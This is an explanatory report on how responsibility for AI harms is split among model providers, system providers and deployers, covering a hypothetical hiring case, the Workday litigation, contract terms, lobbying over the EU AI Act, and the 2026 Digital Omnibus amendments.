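# How industries that use AI lobby over who is liable for it: model providers or deployers

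## Who builds and who uses an AI system, and how the law can divide responsibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) liability law determines who is responsible for harm that an AI system helps cause. A bank may refuse a sound loan application, or an employer may reject a qualified candidate, because of output from software that another company wrote. Usually at least two other companies helped make that software, one that trained the model and another that built a product from it. The European Union and several US states have passed laws that divide responsibility among these companies and their customers, while the United Kingdom has relied mainly on existing law. Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers, schools and manufacturers mostly buy their AI from others, so they have a large stake in how legislators divide responsibility, and their trade associations lobby over it.

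A model provider trains a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many different tasks and go into many products. A system provider builds and sells a finished product, often on someone else's model. A deployer uses the product in its own work. US state laws generally call both kinds of provider "developers". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system "under its authority", except for personal purposes. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both a provider and a deployer.

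### A hiring product and the companies behind it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds a résumé-screening product on the model. The firm writes the model's instructions, decides how to turn the model's answers into a score, and designs the page where recruiters see the ranking. A retailer buys the product, enters its requirements for a store manager, and sets the score below which it rejects applicants. Some months later, the retailer turns out to have been rejecting applicants of one race more often than equally qualified applicants of another.

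The cause could lie in the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, with over 24,000 paired job postings for each model. The one model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black applicants of 0.37 to 3.01 points. The researchers hypothesize that model providers changed how they adjust their models after the initial training. If so, a software firm that replaced an old model with a newer one could change whom its customers interview without any customer changing a setting. The firm can choose among models, but it cannot redo the laboratory's training. The laboratory does not know what this retailer wants in a store manager or whom it hired.

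The cause could instead lie in the product. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a screening experiment with 210 résumés, 14 job descriptions and four models. When a model compared two résumés, the order in which they appeared significantly changed which one it picked. A software firm can guard against this, for instance by running every comparison in both orders. The laboratory cannot do this from its end, and the retailer may not know that the product compares résumés in pairs.

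The retailer also has some control. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), employers that hand screening to a vendor can still reconfigure or switch off features, audit the results, override individual decisions and end the contract. They also write the job criteria, and a badly chosen criterion can exclude people whatever the model does. But they generally cannot inspect the rules the product uses to reach a score.

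A lawsuit against Workday, a human-resources software company, shows how the evidence about an AI system can be split between its vendor and the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias testing. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the court refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court later found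 these data to be in separate customer accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. So employers may never see the vendor's tests, and the vendor can't freely access the outcomes it would need to check its product in real use.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) borrows the term "accountability horizon" from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues to describe how companies in the chain see little beyond the partners they have contracts with. The retailer has a contract with the software firm and probably none with the laboratory.

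Pooling everyone's information would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off score can each look unbiased alone and still discriminate in combination. Such discrimination is also hard to correct, because the employer has the legal duty to fix it but cannot alter the vendor's software, while the vendor cannot change the employer's settings. The study reviews literature and regulation and does not measure how often such combinations occur.

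### Duties before any harm

Legislators can divide responsibility in advance by giving each party duties, such as testing, documentation or notice, that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. The AI Act works mainly this way. It treats software for screening job applicants as a high-risk AI system, a category that covers systems in listed sensitive areas and safety parts of regulated products. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses a hiring product as one of its examples. Under the Act as adopted in 2024 (the EU has since amended it), the duties fall on the invented companies as follows.

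The laboratory must document how it built and tested the model, and must tell the software firm enough about the model's abilities and limits for the firm to meet its own obligations. The software firm, which has the heaviest obligations, must manage risks, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and, before sale, put the product through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. The retailer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee it and stop using it if it proves dangerous.

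A deployer can also become a provider, which carries more duties. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, explain that a company counts as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the retailer had used a general office chatbot to rank applicants instead of the hiring product, it might have taken on all of the software firm's duties. For an industry with thousands of small firms experimenting with chatbots, this is a more pressing worry than the duties the law assigns to deployers.

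New York City instead places every obligation on the employer. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors, who have no duties under the law, can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. They also cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required audit reports. Some employers may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, or may have ignored it, so the figure does not prove that misplaced duties caused the low rate of posting. But it does show that a duty may achieve little when the party who bears it depends on someone else's cooperation.

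Regulators usually enforce advance duties with fines. The rejected applicant gets nothing from a fine, as Teichmann observes of the AI Act, and has to seek compensation under liability law.

### Liability after harm, with and without a solvent defendant

An injured person who sues for money may have to prove that a company was careless. Under product liability law, it can be enough to prove that the product was defective. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this stricter rule to the makers of defective software and components. Discrimination law has its own tests, which traditionally focus on the employer.

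Mobley's case matters to deployers and vendors because it could widen that last category. In July 2024 the court allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' "agent", a word that the US employment statutes contain but do not define. Strydom explains the court's dividing line with the example of an employer who uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty. The maker of the spreadsheet takes no part in that hiring decision. By contrast, the applicants say Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, work that an employer's own staff used to do. Workday disputes this. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company's November 2026 filing, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and stresses that each customer switches on and configures the features. The court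 has not decided whether the tools discriminate, and it will hear the request for a full class action in March 2027.

When more than one company is at fault, the law needs a rule for dividing the damages. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may collect the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties then settle their shares among themselves. Under proportional fault, each party pays only in proportion to its fault. The injured person ends up with the same amount under either rule as long as every party can pay. If one cannot, the injured person loses that party's share under proportional fault but can still collect it from the others under joint and several liability.

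Suppose an applicant's damages are $100,000, and a court finds the developer 30% and the deployer 70% at fault. The deployer is insolvent and has no insurance.

| | Joint and several liability | Proportional fault |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant collects from the developer | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Applicant collects from the deployer | $0 | $0 |
| Applicant's uncompensated loss | $0 | $70,000 |
| Developer's payment beyond its own share | $70,000 | $0 |

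Under the joint rule, the developer can claim the extra $70,000 from the deployer, but an insolvent deployer can pay little of it. If the deployer's remaining assets covered 10 percent of its debts, the developer would recover $7,000. Under the proportional rule, that $7,000 would go to the applicant, who would then have $37,000. In both cases the deployer's insolvency leaves $63,000 unpaid, and the rule determines whether the developer or the applicant bears that loss.

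The joint rule puts the burden on whichever defendant has money and is within the court's reach, whether developer or deployer. If a small software firm has gone out of business and its customer is a large hospital, the hospital pays the software firm's share. Large banks and hospital groups therefore also have reason to dislike the rule, even though it can protect people harmed by a small deployer. Joint liability became a point of dispute in Colorado's special legislative session of August 2025.

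The 30% and 70% in the example are also a simplification. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a hypothetical chain in which one company supplies training data, a second trains the base model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it before a user causes harm. It finds that each party's contribution would be difficult to prove. Under proportional fault, this difficulty directly affects the applicant's compensation, because no party pays more than its proven share. The joint rule lets the applicant collect first and leaves the defendants, who hold most of the evidence, to argue about percentages afterwards. An intermediate solution in the same paper borrows from US law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor pays a share and must prove any claim that its share should be different.

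### What the contracts do

Model providers and deployers have usually divided responsibility by contract long before a court does. The standard terms of the large model providers rely on indemnities, in which one party promises to cover another's legal losses, liability caps, which limit what one party can recover from the other, and usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the model.

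Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* indemnify customers only against claims that the service or its output violates somebody's intellectual property, so they don't cover a rejected applicant's discrimination claim. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims that relate to the customer's inputs or to breaches of the usage policy. The customer is also responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Apart from the indemnities, neither party's liability to the other can exceed the fees of the previous twelve months.

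OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had a similar structure. It capped liability at twelve months' payments, but the customer promised more, agreeing to cover third-party claims related to any application it had built on the service. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also describe an indemnity for intellectual-property claims over outputs.

In the worked example, the software firm has paid an applicant $100,000 under the joint rule, and a court attributes $30,000 of that to the laboratory's model. If the firm spent $10,000 on model access in the past year, a cap of this kind would limit what it could recover from the laboratory to $10,000, and the firm would bear the other $20,000 of the laboratory's share. If the applicant had sued the laboratory directly, the broader indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 agreement could have required the software firm to reimburse the laboratory,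 and the cap did not apply to indemnities. Anthropic's indemnity terms are narrower because they release the customer to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, and a large bank can negotiate better ones than a small software firm can.

The applicant has not signed any of these contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that contract allocates losses between deployer and provider "but not to the person harmed", so it does not reduce what the companies owe to an outsider. Winning a liability rule may therefore achieve less for lobbyists than it seems to. If a statute makes model providers liable but lets them write indemnities, a provider with enough bargaining power can pass much of the cost back to its customers.

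### The party best placed to prevent the harm

Nearly everyone who lobbies on these questions appeals to some version of an idea made famous by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Because that party must pay for harm it fails to prevent, it will take the precautions that are worth taking. By this reasoning, a laboratory that can remove a bias once for every customer seems better placed to bear the cost than ten thousand retailers who would each have to discover it. But two parties may each control a part of the risk that the other cannot correct, such as the laboratory's training of the model and a retailer's careless cut-off score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, states that if several parties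 can each reduce the harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on prevention.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that model providers have greater technical expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers better understand the context of use. A hospital association can cite the first point to argue that model providers should be liable, and a software association can cite the second to argue that deployers should be. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes deployers as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt a model to the setting where harm occurs. Deployers also vary widely, and a global bank with its own team of model testers is in a different position from a dental practice. How far either one controls a model's behaviour is partly a technical question.

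### What associations ask for, and what counts as influence

Deployers' lobbyists make four kinds of request. They can ask legislators to move a duty to the provider, so that the software firm that makes a hiring product, rather than the retailer that uses it, tests it for bias. They can ask legislators to reduce or delay the deployer's own duties, for example by dropping an annual assessment or postponing the start of the law. They can seek a sector exemption, which treats an industry as compliant because it already follows its own sector's rules. A bank would then answer only to its banking supervisor. They can also ask for information from the provider, such as test results, known limitations or notice before a model changes.

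The same letter may contain all of these requests, but they affect the applicant very differently. Moving the testing duty from the retailer to the software firm means someone still tests the system, whereas only deleting the retailer's duty may leave no one testing it. A sector exemption leaves banking or insurance rules to apply instead, so its effect depends on whether those rules address the problem. A right to information, which employers in New York City lacked, keeps the deployer responsible but makes that responsibility easier to carry out.

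An association's membership also affects how its requests should be read. A deployer association, such as a bankers' or hospital association, represents members who mainly use AI built by others. A provider association represents companies that sell models or AI products. Many general business groups are mixed associations, whose members include a substantial number of AI sellers as well as users. A mixed association would probably avoid asking for duties to move from one group of its members to the other, and prefer lighter duties for everyone. A call for "clear responsibilities along the value chain" can therefore mean something quite different when it comes from a bankers' association than when it comes from a chamber of commerce with software companies on its board.

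It is harder to establish that this lobbying worked than that it took place. A match between a request and the final text is the weakest evidence. A retailers' association may have asked for a delay that the software industry and the governor's office also wanted, or that the bill's sponsor had already decided to grant. The evidence is better when one draft contains the duty, the association objects to it in a dated letter, and the next draft omits it or adopts the association's wording. An account from a legislator or official who took part and explains why the text changed is better still, though politicians have reasons to credit some groups and forget others. An association's announcement of victory deserves more caution, because its staff need to show paying members a result. Much lobbying leaves no public record, so a missing document does not prove that a group had no influence. An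 assessment of influence should also include failed requests, since an association that asked for six changes and got one looks more powerful if the other five are left out.

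## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024: how general-purpose models came to carry duties of their own

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 would have given the laboratory in the hiring example almost no duties. The Commission wrote the proposal around finished products with a known use and left out general-purpose models. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) explains that nearly all the obligations fell on the provider of a high-risk system and on its "user", the early drafts' word for a deployer.

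The software firm and the retailer would have had broadly the duties already described for the Act as adopted. The firm would also have had to meet data standards and register the product in an EU database, and the retailer would have had to check that any data it fed in suited the product's purpose. The only provision for suppliers such as the laboratory was a line in the non-binding preamble, under which they should cooperate with the firm and the retailer.

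This could leave a deployer with duties it was poorly equipped to perform. Engler and Renda describe a contractor that builds an AI system directly into a bank's software. The contractor neither puts the system on the market nor uses it, so the bank would count as the provider. If the system were high-risk, the bank would have to assess the conformity of a system it had not built and might not fully understand.

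### The Council's 2022 text and the requests around it

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, added general-purpose AI to the draft Act. France drafted requirements for it while chairing the Council in the first half of 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, governments discussed the French draft on 17 May, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

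Much of the public evidence on how companies reacted comes from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The group's commentary on them is openly hostile to the companies. (The Commission has rejected a later accusation by the group, telling Euronews (2025) that nobody received "structural favouring" in talks on a code of practice for models.) *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the group's first report on the documents, quotes Google's complaint to the Commission that the French draft "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". Google wanted the companies that adapted a model for a high-risk task to comply instead.

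Other model companies made the same request. Microsoft co-signed a 2022 industry letter arguing that model providers cannot "exhaustively guess and anticipate" what others will build (Perrigo 2023, *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*). The Software Alliance, a lobby group that Microsoft founded, wanted the duties to fall on whoever put the model to a high-risk use. In a white paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*).

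This argument has some merit, since the Act sorts AI systems by use and a language model has no particular use. But it addresses only part of the problem, because some faults arise in training, whatever the model is later used for.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, argued that small firms building on general-purpose models could not meet several of the draft Act's requirements on their own. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, an undated page from the second half of 2022, goes through the draft article by article. According to the page, a small firm that uses a model over the internet cannot see the training data, so it cannot meet the rules on data quality. It also cannot write full technical documentation, build accuracy into the model or guarantee that the provider managed risks properly. The alliance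 added that checking each model once, before sale, would be cheaper, because a handful of companies make such models and perhaps hundreds build on them. It therefore asked that model providers make their systems conform to the Act "as much as possible" before selling them.

Most of the alliance's members resemble the software firm in the hiring example, and few resemble the retailer. Their request concerned the split between model providers and system providers. It would help deployers indirectly, if better-documented models led to better products.

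Both sides claimed to speak for small business. The alliance's secretary general told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a Software Alliance letter against the rules, and that the alliance had advised them not to. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed it. The group replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that many European start-ups would fall under the proposed duties. Google and Meta did not answer the Observatory's questions, and Microsoft was "unable to accommodate" a request for comment.

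Industries that use AI are harder to find in this record, partly because the Observatory was investigating large US technology companies. BusinessEurope, a mixed association made up of national business federations, said that broad regulation of general-purpose AI went against the logic of the Act's risk-based approach. It also complained that the high-risk categories overlapped with areas already covered by product-safety laws. The second is a manufacturer's complaint, since those laws govern products such as machinery and medical devices. According to Schyns, Siemens had 12 recorded meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament by January 2023 and Bosch had 9, compared with 28 for Google. The counts do not show what the two manufacturers asked for, and most members did not have to report their meetings.

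The Council's final position gave model companies duties but postponed them. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had specified how, in detailed rules due within eighteen months of the Act's entry into force. Model companies would also have to give software firms that built on their systems the information those firms needed to comply.

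However, a provider that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions would avoid these duties, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If the laboratory's instructions ruled out such uses and the software firm built its hiring product anyway, the firm could bear all the provider duties and have no right to the laboratory's help.

Schyns counts the postponement as a victory for the large technology companies, but it was at most a partial one, since Google and Microsoft had asked for no such duties at all. Bitkom, Germany's digital-industry association, also disliked the outcome. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), it opposed including general-purpose AI and objected to leaving so central a question to the Commission.

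The member states' governments had decided in principle to put duties on model providers before ChatGPT was released to the public. Their ambassadors unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the text in December without reopening it.

### What changed in Parliament after ChatGPT

Members of the European Parliament had also disagreed widely on the question before ChatGPT was released. Schyns lists the amendments party groups had filed by mid-2022. The Greens and the Left wanted any system with indeterminate uses to count as high-risk. The liberal Renew group would have held the original provider only to rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the centre-right European People's Party would have added risk management, data governance and transparency. The conservative ECR group did not want general-purpose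 AI by itself to trigger any duties.

ChatGPT made the argument more urgent. In March 2023 the two members leading the negotiations proposed classifying as high-risk any systems that write complex texts without human oversight. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published that November, counts 67 lobby meetings on AI in March, the most of any month in its 2023 data. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. In April, more than fifty institutions and experts lobbied in the opposite direction with an open letter against exempting general-purpose AI.

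Parliament then dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI and wrote separate duties for "foundation models". Its text, quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models*, defined these as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A provider would have had to show that it had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks, including those to health, safety and fundamental rights. If its model generated text or images, it would also have had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. Unlike the Council's duties, these were in the law itself and applied however the model was used. Parliament adopted the text in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

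OpenAI's influence on this text is better documented than most. In its white paper, OpenAI had asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work, and the text left the amendment out. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil-liberties network, told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request, supported the EU's goal of safe AI and had backed the separate category for foundation models. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and centre-right members agreed with them, so the amendment's removal does not show that OpenAI's paper was decisive.

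Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament also gave deployers a new duty to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before putting it into use. Parliament added a clause under which an unfair contract term would not bind a small company if a larger supplier of AI tools or components had imposed it without negotiation. For a small software firm facing a laboratory's standard contract, this protection might have mattered as much as any of the documentation duties.

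### Opposition from companies that use AI, and from three governments

Within weeks, about 150 European companies published an open letter against Parliament's rules for foundation models. Many of the signatories mainly use AI, and the board chair of the aircraft manufacturer Airbus helped initiate the letter. According to the letter, companies "developing and implementing" these models would face disproportionate costs and liability risks.

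Companies that use AI may have objected to duties on their suppliers because they expected suppliers to pass on the costs or keep their best models out of Europe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May that the company might leave if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the threat. A large manufacturer that retrains models for its own factories might also have feared becoming a provider itself. The letter did not come only from AI users. Another initiator, the former French digital minister Cédric O, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that trains models, and a third was a founding partner of a technology investment fund.

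The French and German governments also had model companies to protect. France had Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which raised 500 million dollars in 2023. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion article in Social Europe, reports that French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October 2023, and that the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In November the three governments reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. If the three governments had prevailed, the legal duties would have stayed roughly where the Commission put them in 2021, with the firms that build and use specific products.

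Spain, which then chaired the Council, sought a compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, describes both institutions as trying to distribute responsibilities along the value chain "more fairly". Spain's draft gave every model provider "very limited obligations", mainly documentation, and added more for models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to threaten, for example, public health or security across the EU. The draft presumed a model to be this capable if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

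The institutions reached a deal in December. They kept the two levels but lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have fallen below the threshold in Spain's draft but is above it in the Act. However, the Act requires evaluation by standard methods only for models with systemic risk, whereas Spain's draft would have required it of every model provider.

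### Who owes what under the final Act

Article 53 requires the laboratory to document its model, tell the software firm enough to understand its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The minimum information for the software firm includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data. It does not include the results of bias tests.

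The duty to inform has two limits that matter to industries that use AI. First, model providers owe the information only to companies that build systems with their models, so a bank that uses a finished product has no claim on the model provider under Article 53 and must rely on what the product's seller provides. Second, providers of free, open-source models need not supply the information unless the model has systemic risk. According to Teichmann, open models carry lighter duties because a provider loses control over a model once it has released it. A firm that builds a high-risk product on such a model must still meet the full duties for that product.

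Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by trying to provoke harmful outputs, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties concern large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons. A mild bias against some job applicants would probably not count as a systemic risk, however many employers it affected, so Article 55 is of little help to the retailer and its rejected applicants.

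Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's purpose, as in the office-chatbot example, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must still cooperate and hand over information unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception is a narrower version of the exemption in the Council's 2022 text, and a chatbot company can use it by including one sentence in its terms.

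The final Act omits Parliament's clause on unfair contract terms and has no other rule that releases a small firm from an unfair term. Article 25 instead requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms. A small firm therefore has a right to a written agreement but gets no help in bargaining over its content. General contract law still governs liability caps and indemnities like those in the large laboratories' terms.

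Article 26 sets out the retailer's duties of use and oversight. As adopted in 2024, it also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Article 27 contains a narrower version of Parliament's fundamental-rights assessment. This duty falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services, but also on banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover.

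Article 26 gives banks one small exemption. A financial institution that follows the internal-governance rules of financial law is treated as having met the duty to monitor its AI systems. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained this exemption for banks, and the Council later widened it to other financial institutions. Lobbying on the published drafts therefore cannot explain the banks' exemption, though earlier lobbying might.

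### When modifying a model makes a firm its provider

Many banks and manufacturers train existing models further on their own data, and the Act did not settle when this makes them model providers with duties under Article 53. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a firm as the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the firm does not know that figure, it uses one-third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one-third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk.

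Suppose a bank adapts a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which a laboratory trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One-third of this is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The bank trains the model further on a billion tokens of its own correspondence, which takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

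| What the bank knows about the original model | Threshold (FLOP) | Bank's training as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Its compute, 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.02% |
| Not its compute; no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1.3% |
| Not its compute; systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.01% |

The bank is far below the threshold in every case. If it knows how much compute was used to train the original model, it could train on almost 5 trillion tokens before becoming a model provider, far more text than a bank is likely to own. If it doesn't know, and the model has no systemic risk, the limit drops to about 80 billion tokens, so a laboratory that doesn't disclose its compute can leave its customer closer to the limit. Even a firm that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes.

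Under this test, then, almost no deployer needs to worry about becoming a model provider. But a firm can still take on a system provider's duties under Article 25, even if it hasn't trained anything.

### Whose requests succeeded

The large model companies lost on several specific requests, although they are often said to have gutted the Act. The table compares requests from the Observatory's documents, OpenAI's white paper and the DIGITAL SME page with the final text.

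| Request | Made by | In the final Act? |
|---|---|---|
| No separate section on general-purpose AI | Industry letter co-signed by Microsoft, 2022 | No |
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose AI | Google and OpenAI, 2022 | Yes |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | No; Article 53 covers others too |
| No special tier for the most capable models | Google, October 2023 | No |
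| No disclosure about copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | No, but a summary is enough |
| No role for independent experts in assessing models | Microsoft, 2023 | Largely; outside testing is not compulsory |
| Models conform to the Act as far as possible before sale | European DIGITAL SME Alliance, 2022 | Partly; information but no conformity assessment |

In February 2023, Schyns predicted that the final negotiations were highly unlikely to produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI. She was partly right, because the duties in Article 53 are modest, but the Act also gave providers of the most capable models binding duties that Google had asked negotiators to reject.

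There is little evidence that deployer associations brought about the duties on model providers. Neither the Council's notes nor the Observatory's reports trace them to an association of banks, hospitals or manufacturers. The French government's draft of May 2022 is the earliest version of the duties in these documents. It predates both ChatGPT and the DIGITAL SME page, which mentions a letter from July 2022. ChatGPT's release probably shaped the duties more than it started them, since Parliament wrote its separate rules for foundation models in the months that followed.

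The evidence that small technology firms influenced the Act is stronger than the evidence that deployers did, because the final text gives the small firms part of what they requested and the Council's stated aim of a fairer distribution of responsibilities resembles their argument. But "the right responsibilities to the right actor" was also a slogan of DigitalEurope, an association whose members include large technology companies, and which wanted companies to settle much of the matter by contract. The most visible intervention by businesses that mainly use AI was the letter of June 2023, which opposed the duties on their suppliers.

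## The EU's 2026 amendments: what banks, insurers and manufacturers asked for

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing and simplifying them. Banks, insurers and manufacturers responded with detailed position papers, though their requests are hard to find in the record of the original negotiations. The European Parliament and Council then adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after the Official Journal published it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

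The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, set out its requests in January in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Insurance Europe, a federation of national insurers' associations, followed in March with *Digital Omnibus*. Both represent deployers, although many of their members also build their own AI systems.

### A fixed delay, with no allowance for late standards

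Under the 2024 Act, the duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they would have applied from 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The delay covered deployers as well as providers, so the retailer in the hiring example gained the same sixteen months as the software firm.

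The Commission had proposed a more complicated delay, in which the duties would start six or twelve months after it declared the standards and guidance ready, and no later than those same two dates. AFME objected that banks would be "working towards multiple unknown compliance deadlines" and asked for a fixed delay to 2 December 2027. Insurance Europe also wanted a fixed date. According to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Parliament and the Council had already agreed on both dates before their negotiations of 28 April.

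The two associations were less successful with their other requests on timing. AFME wanted a further extension if the standards were incomplete at the end of 2026, and Insurance Europe wanted at least six months' notice once the standards were ready. The Omnibus provides neither. Both associations had also asked legislators to pass the delay separately so that companies would know early. Legislators kept the package together, and it entered into force six days before the original deadline.

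Some systems may never have to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit in time exempts the whole type and model. If the software firm sells its hiring product to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same product for years without the high-risk duties, and the retailers that buy it do not have them either. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) AFME had asked whether upgraded versions would qualify. That depends on what counts as a significant design change, and the text leaves unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product is one, even though a new model can change which applicants get an interview.

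### What changed for deployers

Insurance Europe objected most to the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before using certain high-risk systems, a deployer must describe how it will use them, whom they may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee them and what it will do if something goes wrong. Insurance Europe found it hard to justify imposing this duty on banks and insurers but not on most other private deployers of high-risk systems. It also argued that the assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for risky uses of personal data. It asked legislators to remove the rights assessment or, failing that, to combine the two. The German Insurance Association (GDV), in *EU Commission Digital Package*, also asked for the separate requirement to be removed.

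The overlap exists because an insurer can hardly price a life policy without personal data, but Insurance Europe itself acknowledged that the rights assessment is broader. Removing the rights assessment would not have transferred the work to anyone else. The firm that builds a pricing system must manage foreseeable risks, but it may know little about a particular insurer's customers or how the insurer uses the price.

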